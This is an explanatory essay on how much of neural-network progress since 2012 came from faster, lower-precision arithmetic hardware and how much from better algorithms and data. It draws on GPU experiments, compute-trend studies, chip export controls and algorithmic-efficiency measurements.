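# Arithmetic Throughput and Reduced Precision as Drivers of Neural-Network Progress

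## Multiply-accumulates, number formats and training compute

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the network on examples and gradually correcting its errors, and inference is the use of the trained network. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Since 2012, the chips that do this arithmetic have become thousands of times faster, partly because engineers designed them to use shorter, less exact numbers. Over the same period, neural networks have gone from labelling photographs to writing software. Researchers disagree about how much of this progress the faster arithmetic explains. They disagree partly about what to count, so this section begins with that question.

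### What a layer computes

A network is a stack of layers, and a layer is a row of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a separate weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and a neuron's weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 6 = 4.5. A neighbouring neuron does the same with three other weights. If each neuron's weights form one row of a matrix, the layer multiplies that matrix by the vector of inputs, then applies the simple function to each result. When many examples go through together, the vector becomes a matrix with one column per example, so the layer multiplies one matrix by another.

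Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, write the operation that the chips carry out as D = AB + C, where each entry of D is

d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ + c.

A chip can compute a sum of products one pair at a time, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum. Each such step is a multiply-accumulate (MAC). Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × n × k MACs. By convention, a MAC counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP), so the matrix product takes 2mnk FLOP, and a chip's throughput in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is twice its number of MACs per second. The simple functions at the end of a layer need only a few operations for each of the m × n outputs, so they add little to the total when k is in the thousands.

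Other designs arrange the sums differently, but their unit of work is still the MAC. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also multiply some of the activations (the numbers passing through the network) by each other.

### Six operations per parameter per token

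Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this count into a rule of thumb for Transformers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. On the way forward through the network each weight takes part in one MAC per token, which makes 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. For a layer Y = WX this takes two matrix products. One multiplies the error signal from above by the weights, to hand it on to the layer below; the other multiplies it by the layer's inputs, to get the correction for the weights themselves. Each is as large as the forward product, so the backward pass costs about 4N. That gives 6N per token, and for the whole run

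training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

A Transformer's width, d, is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. A standard layer has 4d² weights in its attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and 8d² in its feed-forward part, for a total of 12d². A Transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768 therefore has N = 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million, weights in its layers. Training it on 2 billion tokens takes 6 × 85 million × 2 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

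The rule leaves out the comparison of tokens with each other in attention, which involves no weights. At the context length that Kaplan and colleagues used (1,024 tokens), it would add about 11 per cent to this model's forward pass. They also leave out the embedding table, which converts between tokens and the network's internal numbers. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table would add another 39 million parameters and raise the estimate by 45 per cent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two best-known studies of scaling differ on whether to count these parameters. The choice matters much less for large models, because the weights in the layers grow with the square of the width and the table grows only in proportion to it.

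### Number formats

A FLOP count leaves open how long the numbers are. A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary: one bit for the sign, some bits for an exponent E, and the rest for a fraction M. With m fraction bits, the value is

± 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2^m),

where the bias is a constant that lets the exponent go below zero. The exponent bits set the range between the largest and smallest values, and the fraction bits set how finely the format divides that range. The 1 inside the brackets takes up no storage, so the significand, which is everything inside the brackets, is one bit longer than the fraction.

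Khattak and Mikaitis list the floating-point limits below for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The last column shows the maximum relative rounding error, which *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) gives as 2⁻ᵖ for a significand of p bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.000006% |
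| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.05% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.4% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 6.25% |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 12.5% |
| INT8 | none | none (sign and 7 bits) | 127 (lowest: −128) | 1 | 0.5, at any size |
| FP4 E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 25% |

Subnormal numbers extend a format slightly below its smallest normal value. They drop the implicit 1 and lose precision as they shrink. They matter most in the short formats: the smallest positive subnormal is about 0.002 in E4M3 and 0.5 in FP4.

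FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and fraction. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off, so it keeps FP32's full range but is eight times coarser than FP16. TF32 has the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. It uses 19 bits in arithmetic but still occupies 32 in memory, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes, so it speeds up multiplication without making the data smaller.

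Eight-bit formats have so few bit patterns that their designers had to consider how to use each one. Floating-point standards reserve the top exponent for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid operation. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, kept that convention in E5M2 but dropped most of it in E4M3, which has no infinity. The change freed seven more magnitudes and raised the largest value from 240 to 448. FP4 has no special values. Its only magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which are too few to be of much use for training on their own, so the practical four-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor.

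Short formats usually hold only the inputs to a multiplication. The running sum stays in a longer format, generally FP32, because a short one can round away small additions. For example, BF16 has an 8-bit significand, so it can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so a BF16 running sum of a thousand ones would stop at 256.

### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

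In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other. A binary multiplier does the same with a grid of circuits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 1,024, and the circuitry that sums those products grows with them. Addition needs only one column per bit. A floating-point multiplier multiplies the significands but only adds the exponents, so the number of one-bit products grows with the square of the significand's width.

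In 2014, Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published energy figures that chip designers still use to make this point. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists them alongside circuit areas for the same generation of manufacturing. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 3,495 |
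| FP16 multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 137 |
| FP32 add | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | |
| Read 32 bits from main memory (DRAM) | 640 | |

The square rule predicts that energy and area rise 16 times from 8-bit to 32-bit integers. Energy actually rises 15.5 times and area 12.4 times. Between FP16 and FP32, whose significands have 11 and 24 bits, the rule predicts a factor of 4.8; area rises 4.7 times but energy only 3.4 times. The rule is therefore rough, and in floating point it seems to hold better for area than for energy. It also explains an advantage of BF16 that the table of formats does not show. Because BF16 has an 8-bit significand, its multiplier needs about half the grid of an FP16 multiplier, though both formats use 16 bits. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for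 Deep Learning Training*, give the saving in area and power as one reason to build hardware around BF16.

Lower precision saves a smaller share of the energy in a whole MAC than in its multiplier, because the running sum stays in FP32. On Horowitz's figures, an FP32 MAC uses 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 pJ. An FP16 multiplication with an FP32 running sum uses 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 pJ, which is 2.3 times less. According to *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025), Blackwell's eight-bit formats run at twice the speed of BF16 and its four-bit format at four times the speed. Throughput on these commercial chips therefore also rises less than the square rule alone might suggest, doubling rather than quadrupling with each halving of the bits.

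As the bottom row of the table shows, fetching a number from main memory takes about 170 times the energy of an FP32 multiplication. Dally puts the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction, and collecting its inputs, at 30 pJ, twenty times the energy of a single FP16 multiply-add. Reducing the energy of arithmetic therefore helps little unless each fetch and each instruction serves many operations.

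### The matrix unit

A matrix unit is a circuit that multiplies small matrices in one instruction. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in its datacentres since 2015, is a particularly plain example because it consisted of little else. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe a grid of 256 × 256 cells, 65,536 in all, each able to do one 8-bit integer MAC per clock cycle. The clock ran at 700 MHz. Counting two operations per MAC,

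65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second (INT8).

The cells form a systolic array, in which data moves between neighbouring cells every cycle. Each cell starts with one weight already loaded. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while partial sums move down. In a two-by-two grid with inputs x₁ and x₂, x₁ enters the top-left cell in the first cycle, and the cell computes w₁₁x₁. In the second cycle, that product moves down to the bottom-left cell, which receives x₂ and adds w₁₂x₂ to complete the first output. In the same cycle, x₁ moves right, and the top-right cell computes w₂₁x₁. In the third cycle, that product moves down and x₂ moves right, so the bottom-right cell can add w₂₂x₂ to complete the second output. Both outputs use x₁, but it is fetched only once. On the full grid, 256 values enter from the on-chip buffer each cycle and feed 65,536 MACs.

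Jouppi and colleagues also report that the unit ran at half speed when one side of the multiplication used 16-bit numbers and at quarter speed when both sides did, which amounts to a direct check on the square rule.

Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) most researchers train on, added its own matrix unit, the tensor core, in 2017. The tensor cores on its 2022 H100 chip reach 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, according to the Stanford course slides *Hardware Specialization* (2025). The chip's ordinary arithmetic units reach 134 trillion in FP16 and 67 trillion in FP32. Halving the number length therefore doubles throughput, and the tensor cores increase it by a further factor of about seven, but only for programs that consist of matrix multiplications.

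### Arithmetic intensity

Whether a program can use that speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved to or from memory. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP. In BF16, which uses two bytes per number, the chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving 3n² numbers or 6n² bytes. The intensity is therefore n/3, or about 1,365 FLOP per byte for n = 4,096. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes only 2n² FLOP, but the chip must still read the whole matrix, which is 2n² bytes, so the intensity is about 1 regardless of the matrix's size.

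By Dally's figures, Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 does 312 trillion BF16 FLOP/s and reads about 2 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it needs 156 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. On this chip, the matrix-matrix product takes 0.44 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.05 milliseconds of memory traffic. These can overlap, so arithmetic is the limit. The matrix-vector product takes a tenth of a microsecond of arithmetic and 17 microseconds of reading, so ten times the arithmetic throughput would not make it faster. Training is limited by arithmetic because it pushes thousands of tokens through each layer together, while a language model writing a single reply is limited by memory because it produces one token at a time.

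Shorter number formats speed up both arithmetic and memory access. Alameldeen and Shriraman (2024) list lower precision among the remedies for memory-bound programs in *Domain-Specific Architecture I*, since smaller data arrives sooner. An FP8 matrix takes half as long to read as a BF16 one, even if the multipliers are no faster.

The first TPU had too little memory bandwidth for its arithmetic. Its memory delivered only 34 billion bytes per second, so it needed about 2,700 operations per byte to run at full speed. (Jouppi and colleagues give 1,350 because they count a MAC as one operation here.) Four of the six production workloads they measured fell far short of that threshold. When they modelled changes to the design, memory four times faster tripled average performance. A clock four times faster did almost nothing for those four workloads, and a 512 × 512 grid made the average slightly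 worse. These results complicate the case for crediting progress to arithmetic throughput, though they concern inference, and training makes it easier to keep the arithmetic units busy.

### Utilisation and effective compute

Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a program achieves. On the first TPU, one convolutional network reached 86 of the 92 trillion operations per second, or 93 per cent. One recurrent network, which handles a sequence one step at a time, reached 3 per cent. Another convolutional network reached only 15 per cent despite its high intensity (work per byte), in part because many of its layers were too small to fill the grid.

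For a training run, the pieces fit together as

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time.

The small model above, at 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, would take one A100 about 54 minutes at its BF16 peak. At 40 per cent utilisation it would take two and a quarter hours.

The result a developer gets from a given amount of arithmetic also depends on the method. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same result. If a change to the small model's design has a gain of 3, the new version matches the old one after 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Or the developer can use the full 10¹⁸ and get a result that would have taken 3 × 10¹⁸ with the old design. That last figure is the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated baseline. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in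 the field, uses the same definition in its newsletter (under the name "compute efficiency gain") and warns that the factor may not be constant. A method can have a scale-dependent gain, saving little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one.

Progress can then come from four sources. Better chips raise the throughput per chip. More chips raise the total throughput without any advance in technology, provided someone pays for them. Better algorithms, such as a new network design, and better data, such as cleaner or better-chosen text, raise the compute-equivalent gain without changing the training compute. Reduced precision is harder to classify. The small model needs the same 10¹⁸ operations in FP8 as in FP32, so the benefit appears as a faster chip, but it also depends on algorithms that can train on such coarse numbers without spoiling the result.

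Researchers disagree about what drove the progress. Some credit hardware, as Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, did in a slide headed "Deep Learning was Enabled by Hardware". Others credit algorithms and data, and can cite Epoch AI's estimate that improvements in these reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of several each year. Still others think the two cannot be separated, because researchers favour designs that run well on the chips they have, and chipmakers then build for the designs that succeeded. An idea can therefore succeed because it suits the available chips, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

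## The case that faster hardware drove the progress

By the late 1980s, researchers already had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the procedure behind the backward pass, but neural networks did not dominate the field until about 2012. People who credit hardware argue that the biggest change in between was the fall in the price of arithmetic.

In a *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk (2026), Bill Dally of Nvidia argues that the algorithms and data were in place by 2009, but progress had to wait for computers fast enough to train a large network on a large dataset in a reasonable time. He compares the algorithms to fuel, the data to air, and computing performance to the spark. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally also claims that hardware now limits progress. Nvidia sells the chips, so he has a commercial interest in both claims.

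In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues more broadly that because the cost of computation falls exponentially, general methods that can use more of it overtake methods built on human knowledge within a few years. He names two such general methods, search and learning. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge of the subject would be almost the only way to improve a program.

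Sutton's evidence is historical. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. Sutton chose these cases in hindsight and measured nothing, so the essay does not show how much of the progress came from computation. Algorithms also matter in Sutton's account, because researchers have to find the methods that keep improving as computation grows. Sutton acknowledges that even modern vision networks build in convolution, which is a form of human knowledge about images.

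### Graphics cards before 2012

The hardware view also rests on a series of experiments with graphics processors. These chips were originally built to draw images on a screen, and they do many small calculations in parallel. Until 2007, a programmer who wanted to use one for anything else had to rewrite the problem as graphics operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

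Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used graphics cards to train deep belief networks, which are stacks of layers that learn one at a time from unlabelled data. Published examples had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and the Stanford researchers wanted 100 million. They ran the same training procedure on an Nvidia GTX 280 desktop graphics card and on a dual-core processor in the same machine. With 0.6 million weights, a million training examples took 497 seconds on the processor and 39 on the card, a speed-up of 12.9 times. With 45 million weights, they took almost 35 hours on the processor and 29 minutes on the card, a speed-up of 72.6 times. The card cut the training time for a four-layer network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day.

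These ratios depend heavily on the program. When Raina and colleagues tried a design that broke each layer into many small matrices, the speed-up fell to about ten. As the layer grew, the speed-up rose from 12.9 to 72.6, mainly because the processor became 3.3 times slower per weight, while the card became 1.7 times faster. The experiment compared only running times, so it showed that large networks had become practical to train but not whether they were any better.

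### The plain network of 2010

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, reported a result on accuracy in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used the oldest design available, a network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below, and tested it on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

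Few people expected such a network to work with many layers. The error signal tends to shrink exponentially as it passes back through the layers, so the lower layers barely learn. Researchers had got round this with convolution, which needs fewer weights, or by pre-training each layer separately on unlabelled data. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep plain networks really failed or whether nobody had trained them for long enough. They used ordinary backpropagation without pre-training, in FP32 on a GTX 280, and found that the card ran it 40 times faster than the machine's main processor. The fourth column below multiplies their training times by 40 to estimate roughly how long training would have taken without the card.

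| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Hours on the card | Days at 1/40 of the speed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 39 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 74 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 111 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 191 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 180 | 0.44% |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35 per cent. The previous record was 0.39 per cent, from a convolutional network with pre-training, and the one before that was 0.40 per cent. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected methods that combined the two to prevail. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) lowered the error to 0.31 per cent in a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, by combining several plain networks. They noted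 that nobody else had made a substantial improvement in seven years.

The record error rate of 0.35 per cent represents only four fewer misclassified digits than 0.39 per cent, and chance alone could easily change a count of 35 errors by six. It matters more that a plain network matched the specialised ones at all. This answered the group's question by showing that, on this task, deep plain networks had mainly lacked training time. Training took five days in 2010, but on slower hardware it would have taken six months, which was too long to wait and is probably why nobody had found this out sooner.

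Hardware may not have produced this result alone. Before every pass through the training set, a program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 images, so the network rarely saw the same one twice. Cireşan and colleagues say this kept a network with 12 million weights from memorising the examples. The warping technique dates from 2003, not the 1980s, and the paper reports no run without it, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the card and how much from the extra data. The technique also builds in human knowledge, which is awkward for Sutton's argument. The warps imitate the unsteadiness of a hand, and the program tilted the 1s and 7s less than other digits because they look alike.

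However, generating those images also required computation. Each pass took 93 seconds on the main processor, and the card made it ten times faster, so fast hardware in effect supplied the missing data.

The card's memory bandwidth may have contributed as much as its arithmetic. The network corrected its weights after every image, so each layer multiplied a matrix by a vector, an operation that memory bandwidth usually limits. Cireşan and colleagues report up to 5 billion weight updates per second. If each update moves 12 to 16 bytes, that is 60 to 80 billion bytes per second, and Raina and colleagues put the same card's bandwidth at about 100 billion.

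### AlexNet and what else it needed

AlexNet persuaded many people that neural networks could handle photographs, which success on MNIST's small grey images of digits had not done. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. It had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two GTX 580 gaming cards. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Training took five to six days, though Dally's talk gives about two weeks. At a fortieth of the speed, the ratio Cireşan and colleagues had measured, five to six days of training would have taken about seven months.

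The obvious objection is that AlexNet benefited from more than fast graphics cards. It was trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of labelled photographs than earlier researchers could use. It used rectified linear units, which turn negative sums into zero and train faster than neurons with the older S-shaped functions. It also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Without dropout, it would have overfitted, learning the training images too closely to do well on new ones.

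Dally argues that a lack of data was not holding back progress, because large image collections existed by 2009. But the same reasoning counts against the GPU, since CUDA had been available since 2007 and Raina and colleagues had published their speed-ups in 2009. Dropout arrived only in 2012, so if credit goes to whichever ingredient came last, dropout deserves it more than the GPU. Dally's list of algorithms from the 1980s (convolution, gradient descent and backpropagation) is accurate but leaves out dropout and rectified units.

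A better reply is that some of these additions are practical only when arithmetic is fast. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed. A million photographs are not much use if training on them takes seven months. AlexNet's designers expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone would improve their results.

This reply does not apply to rectified units, which reduce the computation needed. In the designers' comparison, on a smaller set of images, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older function. That gain is much smaller than the factor of 40 from the graphics card, but the two multiply, and the gain from rectified units came from an idea rather than from hardware. For AlexNet itself, it seems fairest to call the cards necessary but not sufficient. If several ingredients are each necessary, removing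 them one at a time cannot establish how much of the result to credit to each.

### Twelve cards against a thousand machines

A closer comparison of hardware came a year after AlexNet. In 2012, researchers at Google had trained a network with more than a billion parameters on still images from YouTube, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for several days. The images had no labels, but after training some of the network's neurons responded to faces and to cats. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated the work at Stanford, with a co-author from Nvidia. They used three servers with four GTX 680 gaming cards in each, and each card could do about a trillion FP32 FLOP/s. Their network had 1.8 billion parameters and closely followed Google's. It trained in a couple of days, and its best neuron could tell faces from other images with 88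 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for guessing.

Because the method barely changed, this is better evidence about hardware than AlexNet is. Twelve gaming cards had replaced a thousand machines. What the cards lowered, though, was the cost of a known result, and when Coates and colleagues used more of them to go beyond that result, it did not improve. They trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters on 16 servers, which took about three days. The accuracy of its best neurons was lower for every object tested:

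| Object | Guessing | 1.8 billion parameters | 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Substantial tuning improved the larger network's results only slightly, and Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. This counts against the view that faster arithmetic is enough. Later language models improved predictably with size, but they used a different design and training task.

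The group's first program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. They rearranged the neural network's neurons into blocks, with every neuron in a block taking input from the same patch of the image, so that the card could process each block as an ordinary matrix multiplication. The main operations then ran at between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s. They also had to connect the servers with a specialised high-speed network, because over ordinary Ethernet the cards would have computed for milliseconds and then waited seconds for each exchange of data.

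### "AI and Compute"

By 2018, the hardware argument was supported by a trend in training compute as well as by experiments. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute used to train well-known models. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations. Otherwise, they multiplied out the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming 33 per cent utilisation for GPUs. Both methods put AlexNet at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

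"AI and Compute" found that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled about every two years, close to the pace at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth in the chart mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, although many people read it as evidence of what faster chips had done. Their worked examples support their explanation. For example, Neural Architecture Search, which designs networks by training thousands of candidates, used about 5,300 times as much compute as AlexNet. It ran on 400 times as many chips for five times as long, and each chip was only 2.7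 times faster in FP32.

"AI and Compute" also lists important results that needed very little compute. The first Transformer, in 2017, used about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet but only about 1/350 as much as Neural Architecture Search, so it is hard to argue that the important ideas came from the largest runs. The paper also gives a practical reason for studying compute, which is that it is much easier to measure than algorithms or data. This may have led people to give compute somewhat too much credit for the progress.

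The trend continued, but more slowly. Within two months of the original post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned how long experiments could keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* later put the growth at four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Over six years, tenfold annual growth multiplies compute by a million, while growth of four to five times a year multiplies it by 4,000 to 16,000.

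Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same data also support a less hopeful forecast than the usual one. If the advances of those six years took 300,000 times more computation, then each unit of computation contributed rather little, and progress should slow once budgets stop growing. In both readings, compute drives progress. Epoch AI partly agrees, attributing about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. But scale comes from spending as well as from faster chips, and a trend in total compute doesn't show how much each contributed.

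### Chip controls as a natural experiment

All of this evidence comes from giving researchers more hardware. US export controls on advanced chips do roughly the opposite, taking hardware away from Chinese developers. This makes them a useful natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes one factor for some people and, ideally, leaves everything else the same.

The controls have left China with much less hardware. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing performance and China 15 per cent. Yet The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes Chinese companies as competitive with their American rivals at substantially lower cost. Chinese models should be far behind if chips alone determined progress.

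One possible explanation is that the controls didn't stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips, which they could rent in data centres abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, says that chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers of US chips now need a licence if a data centre abroad will provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

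People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, and thinks the interval could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. They also said that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and that the new rule could push the launch into 2027. These forecasts came from anonymous insiders when the rule was a week old. One of them said GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation.

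Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, spoils the experiment because it has given Chinese developers a partial substitute for the chips they lack. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), shows how common the practice has become. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

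A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and listed distillation alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Z.AI, for example, says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger.

*Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* (The Information, 2026) reports that the US government tightened access to chips in the same period that American AI companies tightened access to model outputs. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, either restriction could be the cause. Chinese firms may also get around the restrictions on model outputs, as they did with chips. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to Google's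 and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access.

Distillation would be hard to classify even if the two restrictions had come years apart. A Chinese developer can use an American model's answers as training data, which adds almost nothing to the developer's own training compute. But the American company needed an enormous amount of computation to build that model. Counting only the Chinese developer's FLOP therefore attributes to data a gain that came partly from the American company's chips.

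## The case that algorithms and data drove the progress

People who credit algorithms and data measure how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed result. They argue that this amount has fallen faster than chips have improved, so most of the gain in efficiency must have come from better methods and data.

### The cost of matching AlexNet

The best-known measurement of algorithmic progress is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), written at OpenAI two years after Danny Hernandez co-wrote "AI and Compute". Hernandez and Brown compared 16 image networks by the training compute each needed to match the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, which included the right category in its top five predictions for 79.1 per cent of the images. The study covers only image recognition between 2012 and 2019, but later estimates follow the same logic.

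They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the training set. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images is the same for both and cancels out, so the gain is

(90 ÷ 4) × (0.77 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 44.

| Network | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Reduction in compute against AlexNet |
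|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 (needs more) |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The compute required fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law gives a factor of 11 over the same period. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including sparser connections between neurons, residual connections (which let a signal skip layers) and batch normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable).

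The figure of 44 depends somewhat on how the gain was measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rates fall more smoothly during training, and this change alone often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

The comparison with Moore's law has a bigger problem, because Moore's law describes transistors, and the chips used for neural networks improved much faster than that. The H100's peak FP16 throughput is at least several hundred times the FP32 throughput of a 2012 gaming card. Halving the compute requirement every 16 months for ten years would reduce it about 180-fold, so the hardware probably improved faster per chip than the algorithms did. But an H100 costs far more than a gaming card. *Compute Requirements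 for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that throughput per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or only about 14-fold in a decade. Algorithms therefore seem to have improved faster than chips when hardware progress is measured per dollar.

### Results that nobody had reached before

A fixed threshold shows how much less compute an old result came to need, but not what made new results possible. By 2019 nobody was trying to match AlexNet. VGG and ResNet, which raised the accuracy record well beyond AlexNet's, do badly in the table because their designers built them for a harder target.

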